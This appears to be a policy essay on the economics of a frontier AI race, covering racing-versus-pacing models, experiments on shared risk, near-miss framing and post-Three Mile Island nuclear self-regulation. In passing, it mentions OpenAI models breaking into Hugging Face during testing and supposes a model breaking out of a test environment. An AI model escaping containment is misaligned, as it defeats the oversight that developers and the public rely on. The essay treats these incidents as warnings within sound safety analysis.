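At a hazard of 0.02, an agreement to pace forever would collapse, because either company can guarantee itself at least 14.3 by racing. Better communication would not help, since both companies prefer the race. Yet the race carries an 18% chance of disaster in the first ten years, which the public might find far too high. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only possible outcome if companies also discount the future heavily enough. The companies in this example do not, so occasional slowdowns might still be possible.

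At a hazard of 0.20, a company in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did. This happens when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 here.

The table expresses the later-correction argument mathematically. As the danger grows from the top row to the bottom, the companies' own interests shift from racing to pacing, without anyone becoming more altruistic. But the table holds the reward for speed constant. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing is worth 10 and racing about 9.1. If *α* then rises from 0.3 to 0.34, pacing is worth 12.5 and racing 14.3, so the companies prefer to race again. As in the simple decision rule, the companies shift to pacing only if the danger outgrows the reward for speed.

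Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up little speed by keeping level with a threshold that moves quickly. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, permanent pacing becomes possible once the hazard reaches 0.02, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds 0.06 instead of 0.15.

### Why the companies may race when both would rather stop

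At a hazard of 0.10, both companies would rather have 10 than 6.7, but they may still end up racing. If they are equally capable and only one slows down, the other becomes more capable, and its capability alone determines the risk. The company that slowed down loses profits without reducing the risk.

A company that is ahead can lower the risk by slowing, at least until its rival catches up. In the example, each year of slowing reduces its hazard by 0.10 and its growth by 0.15, so it keeps going. If both companies slow together, each loses only 0.05 in growth, because the other's progress no longer cuts into its profits. The difference between these two losses is (1 − *g*)*β*. The more business the companies take from each other, the wider the range of hazard levels at which both want to stop but neither will stop first.

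Pacing in this range depends on what each company expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that both companies can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once either one races. The threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium, so carrying it out is in a company's own interest. Companies could therefore move from racing to pacing even if the danger and the prize did not change, as long as each was convinced the other would pace too. A public commitment by several developers at once could help create that expectation, although either company's doubts could end it.

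Cooperation between companies isn't always safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that when companies are patient enough, as they are in this example, both can earn more than 10 by taking turns at risky development.

### A late start

Companies that have already raced far past the safety threshold have to stop completely and wait for safety to catch up before they can begin to pace their development. Their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait.

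In the worked example with a hazard of 0.10, suppose the companies are level with each other but 1 unit above the threshold. Safety would take two years to catch up. Waiting is worth about 7.6 to each company and racing 6.7, so they would rather wait. At 2 units, the wait takes four years and is worth only 6.2, so they would rather keep racing. The break-even point is about 1.6 units. Companies that started level with safety would reach it after a little over three years of racing.

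Companies that understood the danger all along could therefore pass a point after which this understanding would no longer make them stop. Fudenberg and Koh find such a point whenever the companies strictly prefer pacing to racing at the threshold. This is a serious problem for the view that developers will correct course later, because delay weakens their incentive to do so.

### Hidden capabilities

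Developers often use a model internally for some time before they release it, and competitors may not know how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh added this to their model of the race as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A company sees its rival's progress only after the lag, and a capability brings in profit and creates risk only once the company deploys it.

The lag gives a company time to cheat. It can agree to pace, race in secret, and build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival may then race as well, but the cheat keeps its lead. Here is what secret racing is worth in the example, where honest pacing is worth 10:

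| Lag before the rival finds out | Value of cheating at a hazard of 0.10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 7.9 |
| 5.75 years | 10 |
| 8 years | 11.1 |

At this hazard, pacing can last if cheating is detected within about 5.75 years. At a hazard of 0.06, where pacing has only a small advantage, cheating must be detected within about one year. Above 0.15, pacing can last however long detection takes, and below 0.05 it cannot last even if detection is very fast. These times come from invented numbers, but the general pattern, that companies need to detect cheating fastest when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile, does not.

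A company may therefore benefit from letting outsiders watch it, because a rival can more easily trust a company that can't cheat in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator, such as the AI-testing organisation METR, to follow a developer's internal progress and report it before release.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams take more risk when they know more about one another. But teams in their model can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, whereas a company in the newer model can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when developers have an agreement to enforce, and it could increase risk when they don't.

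Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the problem with secrecy, because they treat a model as harmless until its release. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tried to quantify two reasons for racing. One is the prize, since finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of leading the market. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality: a developer's speed endangers its rivals' businesses as well as its own, but the developer considers only the damage to its own.

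In the model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each still has a business, and one also wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A developer that finishes a year before its two rivals, which finish together, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three finish together.

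If development is slower, developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, because safety knowledge grows with time. But they also spend more months at each level with systems that are already dangerous. Gan compared racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer and maximises their combined payoff.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
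|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost halts capability research for close to six years, and the model leaves out what customers would pay during that time. A one-year delay seems more realistic and would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

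Gan also calculated how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the sum of each month's hazard over the takeoff) for developers to accept it. Developers acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. A racing developer would require about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Ordinary impatience for profit accounts for 0.0025 of this, the externality for 0.005 and the prize for 0.075.

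The prize's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule depends on whether it is removed before or after the externality, because the two forces reinforce each other. With three developers, the externality triples every reason to hurry, including the prize. Removing the prize first would eliminate 91% of the difference, while removing it after the externality would eliminate only 39% of the original difference. The average of the two figures is 65%.

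All these results rest on illustrative inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much the prize would have to matter for developers to race this hard, but not to predict whether they will.

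Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Safety a racing developer demands for a month's delay, compared with the common rule | 33 times as much | 6.9 times as much |
| Share of the difference in risk due to the prize, on average | 65% | 44% |

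A common rule still helps at the lower risk, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, and the externality matters more than the prize on average. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the externality would push developers past the 50% research share even without a contest for the prize. The conclusion that the prize drives the race therefore holds only if the risk is high.

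The two columns don't show whether greater danger makes developers slow down, because Gan adjusted the strength of competition so that developers would race equally fast in both. When competition stays the same and speeding up research becomes more dangerous, developers in Gan's model slow down, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Developers also speed up when safety improves. If each month of safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. The charity in the earlier example had the same problem when it paid for safety work and companies cut back their own.

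Racing also limits what larger safety budgets can achieve. In Gan's model, if every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers put all of the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1% with the same safety budget. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it covers safety audits but not speed.

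Safety work can increase without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that moves computing power from serving customers to safety work, mostly early in the takeoff. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it starts at 75%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%, without delaying capabilities. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. However, the model has only one developer, so no rivals might take that developer's customers.

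Developers also slow down less when the takeoff is shorter. If the competition for the prize stays the same but the takeoff at full speed would last 36 months instead of 18, developers put 33% of their computing power into capability research. If it would last 12 months or less, they put in 95%, the most the model allows. When AI advances very quickly, an extra month means another month with highly dangerous systems, so a delay removes less risk. If AI speeds up its own development, developers could therefore have less reason to slow down when the danger is greatest.

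### When only one developer holds back

Gan also models one developer cutting its research share to 0.06% on its own. Its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring.

Most of the fall of 18 percentage points comes from Gan's assumption that each developer creates a third of the danger. A developer that nearly stops therefore removes almost a third of the total hazard, which alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 61%, even if its rivals ignored it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable company creates risk, so one of two equally capable companies would achieve nothing by stopping. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions. Any developer's system might get out of control, but a less capable one is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

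In Gan's model, rivals respond to restraint by slowing down only because the prize is large. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business, they could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

If every developer published its capability research immediately, the race in this model would slow without a speed limit. Nobody could get ahead, so speeding up would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning. Each developer's research would also advance everyone equally, and Gan shows that developers would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

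### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

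They also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing disaster whoever builds it, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the winner earns 50 if there is no disaster. Winning is then worth −40 on average, and losing is worth −60. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner.

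A firm in this position already knows that the race is a bad bet. A warning shot that raised its estimate of the danger might not stop it, because its rivals would seem more dangerous too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments by firms, or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

Gan reaches a similar result with a model in which every additional developer adds its own computing power to the total. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in the maximum of 95%. Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to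 five.

In most of these models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. Whether the future will be safer therefore depends partly on whether the number of frontier developers grows or shrinks, and that number has little to do with how well developers understand the danger.

### When business customers compete on safety

Competition looks more helpful in Tsoy's model of everyday errors, where it pushes businesses that build on a supplier's language model to spend heavily on safety. A business that makes its chatbot safer pays for fewer accidents, so its costs fall and it can take sales from its competitors. The businesses together overspend on safety because part of each one's gain is its competitors' loss.

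The supplier has the opposite problem. According to Tsoy, it may invest too little because it negotiates its fee with each customer separately and captures only part of the benefit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it could make its model safer for $60 million, and that this would save ten customers $10 million each. If it can capture half of that $100 million benefit, it earns only $50 million more and doesn't make the improvement. The customers would gladly cover the remaining $10 million together, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so.

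In Tsoy's model, the supplier's incentive to invest in safety gets stronger as AI spreads. Each improvement makes the AI safer for every customer, so the return is larger when there are more customers, and the supplier's investment does not fall as the market grows. This supports the later-correction argument for ordinary faults, but not for catastrophes, which the model leaves out. Even ordinary faults may persist, because fierce competition can leave customers with too little profit to spend on safety themselves. A legal minimum standard would raise safety, but a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

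### What the models assume

Developers in these models know how dangerous their technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they know exactly where the safety threshold lies and what the hazard is above it. Real developers disagree about both. Suppose the true hazard in the worked example is 0.10, but one company believes it is 0.04. That company expects racing to be worth at least 11.1 and pacing 10, so it races. Its cautious rival can't sustain the agreement alone, so the most optimistic developer may determine how fast everyone moves.

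The models also assume that time spent waiting makes AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the companies do, and in Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows steadily even if capabilities stand still. Some researchers think they can learn how to control advanced systems only by building slightly weaker ones first. If they are right, a pause would also slow safety research, and pacing would be less useful. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no knowledge, developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule, because a delay would only prolong the danger.

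In these models, each company is also perfectly rational and acts like a single person who weighs all its future profits. But a real executive who expects to leave in three years may care much less about a disaster in ten. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience favours racing when the hazard grows as companies race ahead. When rational companies could end up either racing or pacing, which one happens depends on whether people trust one another. Researchers can study this by watching real people play such games.

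Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's both assume that a disaster destroys everything the developers have at stake, which makes companies more afraid than they would be of most accidents. If each disaster destroyed only half of their future profits, companies would treat a hazard of 0.10 as if it were 0.05, and pacing would no longer be better than racing in the worked example. On the other hand, the companies in these models consider only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about harm to the rest of society.

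## Experiments with people in races and shared risks

The companies in these models work out their own interests perfectly, which people seldom do. Economists and psychologists have therefore watched volunteers play simple games that imitate a race or a shared danger, usually for small sums of real money. Some experiments vary the penalty for recklessness, others vary how clearly people can see a common danger, and a few test what people learn from a narrow escape.

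### A race between pairs of online workers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether a heavier penalty makes competitors more careful. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and put them in pairs. The two people in each pair played companies competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

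In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more points in that round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. The race ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

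However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, a risk that losing players did not face. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. With a cap of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Players could see their current risk on the screen.

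Under these rules, a nine-round race gives the following average earnings in points:

| Cap on the risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe, the other always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

With a cap of 60% or 90%, two players do much better if both stay safe. But a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. With the 90% cap, that choice carries a 10% risk over nine rounds and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. A player who makes one unsafe choice to get ahead therefore faces only a mild penalty, unlike the severe one for a player who is always reckless.

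### What the race experiment found

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected people to choose unsafe less often with a cap of 90% than with a cap of 60%. They also expected a person's willingness to take risks, measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict how often that person chose unsafe.

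The data supported neither hypothesis. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards. Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time with either cap, and appetite for risk made no detectable difference. The higher cap cut an always-unsafe winner's chance of keeping the money from 40% to 10%, yet the published figures rule out a large effect on players' choices. They do not rule out a small one, as a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have missed a fall of about 5 percentage points in unsafe choices.

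Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players with this cap chose unsafe 64% of the time, so a penalty may matter when it rises from a very low level. The evidence for this is weak because the difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not once the analysis accounted for other factors, such as nationality and the rival's moves. The mix of nationalities also differed, with South Africans making up 67 of the 97 players with the 10% cap and 24 of the 105 with the 60% cap.

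Since the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the same data. Such exploratory results need more caution, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The firmest finding is that people copied their rivals. If a player had just played safe, their odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times higher after a rival's unsafe move than after a safe one (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). For example, a 50% chance of choosing unsafe would rise to about 65%. However, the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards unsafe play. It puts the odds only about 1.3 times higher, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

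The evidence that people took more risk when they fell behind is weaker still, although it gave the paper its title. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113) that differed only in leaving out each player's first move. It also appeared only when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

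A player who is behind in this game might take more risk because only winners can suffer a setback, so they have little to fear from unsafe choices unless they go on to win. Real developers are in a similar position if they expect losing the race to bankrupt them, since a fine or a lawsuit can't take much from a company that has already failed.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure instead of only raising the risk to each competitor. Their experiment did not test this directly, because every player had a rival and the prize was always the same. Without solo players for comparison, we can't tell how many of the unsafe choices were due to competition. They also warn that the copying may not be cause and effect, since each move depends on everything both players have done before.

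The planned result matters most for the later-correction argument. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk rose by half, even though they knew exactly how large the risk was, saw it grow on the screen and would have borne the loss themselves.

### When everybody shares the loss

In that game, a reckless winner harmed nobody else. A catastrophe caused by AI would also hit competitors. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues devised a game with this kind of shared risk for *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, each person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they all risked losing their remaining money, with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% depending on the version of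 the game.

A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €36 when the risk was 10%, €20 when it was 50%, and €4 when it was 90%. Selfish players should therefore want their group to reach the target at 90% risk, be indifferent at 50%, and prefer to gamble at 10%.

Behaviour roughly followed these incentives. Every group missed the target when the risk was 10%, and nearly all missed it at 50%. At 90%, about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version of the game ten years later as a baseline for studying inequality.

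Greater danger made people more careful here, which supports the later-correction argument. One likely reason this differed from the race is that nobody could win a prize by paying in less than the others. But half the groups still failed when failure meant almost certain loss, because each player was tempted to save money and let the others make up the difference.

The players in Milinski's game could not talk to each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a later experiment with a collective risk, in which messages about how players felt and what they expected improved the outcome. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on players who were determined to let others pay.

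### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, and the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the safety threshold lies, but real AI developers are uncertain where the danger begins.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this kind of uncertainty with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a joint project. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost money.

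In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips, and each member lost €15 if the group fell short. Other versions made the loss uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. A computerised spinning wheel settled the uncertain numbers after everyone had chosen. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

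| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Chips pledged by the group | Chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students coped well when they did not know how bad the loss would be. When they did not know the threshold that would trigger it, they proposed and pledged more than the other groups but bought only about half as much. In 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, the loss was certain before the wheel turned, and in the other four its probability was at least 80%.

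The incentives explain much of this. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine students buy 135 chips between them, the last student can spend €6 on the remaining 15 chips and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The €0.05 payment brings the buyer's gain to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten students together gain €2 from each expensive chip, so the group would benefit if everyone bought more of them, but each student does better by not buying any.

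A frontier developer that does not know the threshold for catastrophe faces a similar choice with each release, since each one seems to add only a little risk. The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about voluntary promises. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

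Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that better science would solve the problem for climate change, because much of the uncertainty about the threshold can't be removed. They recommended treaties that give each country a reason to join regardless of what it believes about the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries outside the agreement.

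### How precise a warning has to be

If an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation, a warning that reduces the uncertainty should help. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much the uncertainty would have to shrink, using the same game with an average threshold of 150 chips. No group avoided the loss when the threshold could lie between 140 and 160. Four groups in ten avoided it when the range was 145 to 155, and eight in ten did when the threshold was known exactly.

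These groups knew the range from the start, whereas a real warning would arrive after people had got used to a vaguer danger. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) built an experiment around this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 students and other members of the University of Western Australia into groups of six and gave each person 40 Australian dollars. As in Milinski's game, players paid into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of the threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining money.

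Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

| Information about the threshold | Average total paid in | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
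| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

Payments jumped in the round after the precise warning arrived, and over the second half of the game they were significantly higher than in groups that received no warning. The vaguer warning had no statistically detectable effect, although it ruled out 70% of the original range. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from three successful groups to seven could be due to chance.

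Warning shots in AI are likely to be far less informative than either of these announcements. If a model breaks out of a test environment, developers learn that a danger exists, but not how many more generations of models they can safely build. If real decision-makers behave like these players, they may respond to such an event with many proposals and pledges but much less actual restraint.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. Telling developers that a catastrophe is possible may therefore do some good even if nobody can say when it becomes likely. But players in these experiments knew the odds for each possible threshold, and nobody knows them for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a 2024 study, some experiments have found that groups do worse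 when they don't know the odds, while others have found no significant difference.

### Whether a narrow escape teaches caution

The balance between failures and safety spending described earlier works only if visible failures alarm people. A near miss tests this, because people can see how close they came to disaster without suffering one.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who had failed. NASA staff made the same mistake as the students, although their agency had lost two space shuttles and their crews.

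Dillon and Tinsley then studied people's own decisions. Everyone received the same data on how often failures occurred, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more likely to choose the risky option. The calculated risk was the same for both groups, but reading about the near misses made it feel smaller.

It can be reasonable to feel a little safer after a good outcome. Suppose an engineer thinks a procedure fails either 10% or 50% of the time, and considers both equally likely. The overall risk is then 30%. After one success, the engineer should lower this to about 24%, because success is more likely if the procedure is the safer kind. But if long records already show the procedure fails 30% of the time, one more success should change almost nothing. Dillon and Tinsley's participants were given failure data and still felt safer because of earlier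 luck.

AI developers have no long records of this kind, so an uneventful release gives them some reason to feel safer. But they would be wrong to take the same reassurance from a release that avoided harm only by chance. A board that judged its executives as Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the managers would reward a chief executive for a reckless release that happened to cause no harm, even if everyone on the board had seen the danger.

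Later experiments qualified this finding. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used stories about hazards such as a hurricane and a storm that threatened an oil rig. People became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. For example, if a mudslide misses a house because of the way some trees happen to stand, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it.

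How people describe an incident may therefore matter as much as the incident itself. If staff shut down a misbehaving model before it harms anyone, the developer can report that outcome, while an outside investigator can report what would have happened if staff had noticed a day later. Both accounts would be true, but the experiments suggest that only the investigator's would make people more careful, and the developer has a commercial reason to prefer its own. Much of this research comes from one small team, so independent replications would make the conclusion more secure.

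### From volunteers to boards and governments

Most of these participants were students or online workers with little to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han paid £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. People may take more risks with a few pounds they have just received than a board would with a trillion-dollar company. But a developer also stands to gain far more, so it isn't obvious that higher stakes would make people more careful overall.

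Shah expected leaders to be careful largely because an AI catastrophe would kill them too. Experiments can't test that because they can't make participants fear for their lives, and the worst outcome in these games is a lost bonus.

Companies and governments also make decisions differently from individuals. They can hire experts, deliberate for months and learn from earlier mistakes. They can also inspect one another, sign contracts and pass laws, which the players could not. In these respects, they have a better chance of cooperating than anonymous strangers who meet once at a computer. But they also face difficulties that the experiments leave out. Chief executives answer to investors, ministers answer to voters, and neither group is told the probability of a catastrophe, as the players were.

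The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how AI developers will behave. Fernández Domingos and Han could probably have raised or lowered their 56% by changing the points on offer. Patterns that recur under different conditions are more informative, and the best example is the harm done by an uncertain threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg found it in groups of ten German students who made a single decision, and Hurlstone and colleagues found it in groups of six Australians who played ten rounds. Two of the four versions of the Australian experiment repeated an earlier study by Dannenberg and others, in which groups paid in an average of €121 with a known threshold and €101 with an unknown one. The Australian groups paid in $119 and $101 respectively.

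## How other industries changed after disasters

Company boards and governments responding to real disasters have had far more at stake than the volunteers in these experiments. If visible danger makes decision-makers more careful, industries should have become safer after disasters. Some did, but the improvements often addressed only part of the danger, and governments later undid some of them.

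### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The control room instruments showed the valve was closed. Operators believed that water still covered the reactor's core, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The about two million people living in the surrounding area received an average radiation dose of roughly 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and investigators found no detectable health effects. These figures come from the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors.

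Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors had limited reason to do more than the rules required. Federal law capped their liability to the public for an accident, and no American commercial reactor had had one this serious. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations".

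The accident hurt the plant's owner first, because the reactor never ran again and the clean-up lasted until 1993. The NRC then imposed costs on every other reactor owner. It required better equipment and operator training, set up a separate enforcement office, and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. The power companies also acted together. *Industry response to Three Mile Island*, an article published in their research institute's journal the same year as the accident, described three new arrangements: a centre for safety analysis, a mutual insurance scheme, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which would police how they ran their plants.

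Nuclear companies paid for inspections of one another because a second accident at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history by Rees, takes its title from this shared risk and argues that self-regulation was surprisingly successful. The companies' fear proved reasonable when the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to close all its reactors and halted the nuclear revival that many people had expected in the United States.

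### How INPO makes carelessness expensive

The most detailed account of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill and considered whether oil companies should copy the nuclear industry. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people, two-thirds of them on loan from the industry, and graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Around 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

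Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in private and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's joint insurer also saw the grades, though the public never did. It covered plant damage and the cost of lost power, and it charged less for sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would probably have lost this insurance. In terms of the decision rule, companies now faced a penalty for poor safety every year, whether or not an accident happened.

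INPO still took years to acquire real power. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they had found employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island. The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority, but INPO could not have closed the plant without the NRC.

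Safety also turned out to be profitable. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and later more than 90%, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at a hypothetical but ordinary price of $40 per megawatt-hour, those extra 30 percentage points bring in about $105 million a year. Some of the increase came from faster refueling, but plants with fewer faults also have fewer emergency shutdowns. Each shutdown costs roughly $10 million even in a simple case, according to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Companies therefore had a financial reason to continue their safety work after their fear of another accident had faded.

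The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some of INPO's inspections were not rigorous enough and that it depends on money from the companies it inspects. Nobody can say how many accidents INPO prevented, because serious ones were already rare.

### How long the nuclear reforms lasted

INPO has survived for 47 years, and every American power company with a nuclear plant still belongs to it. Government oversight has been less stable. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how regulation and enforcement increased after 1979, and how a Republican Congress attacked both in the 1990s.

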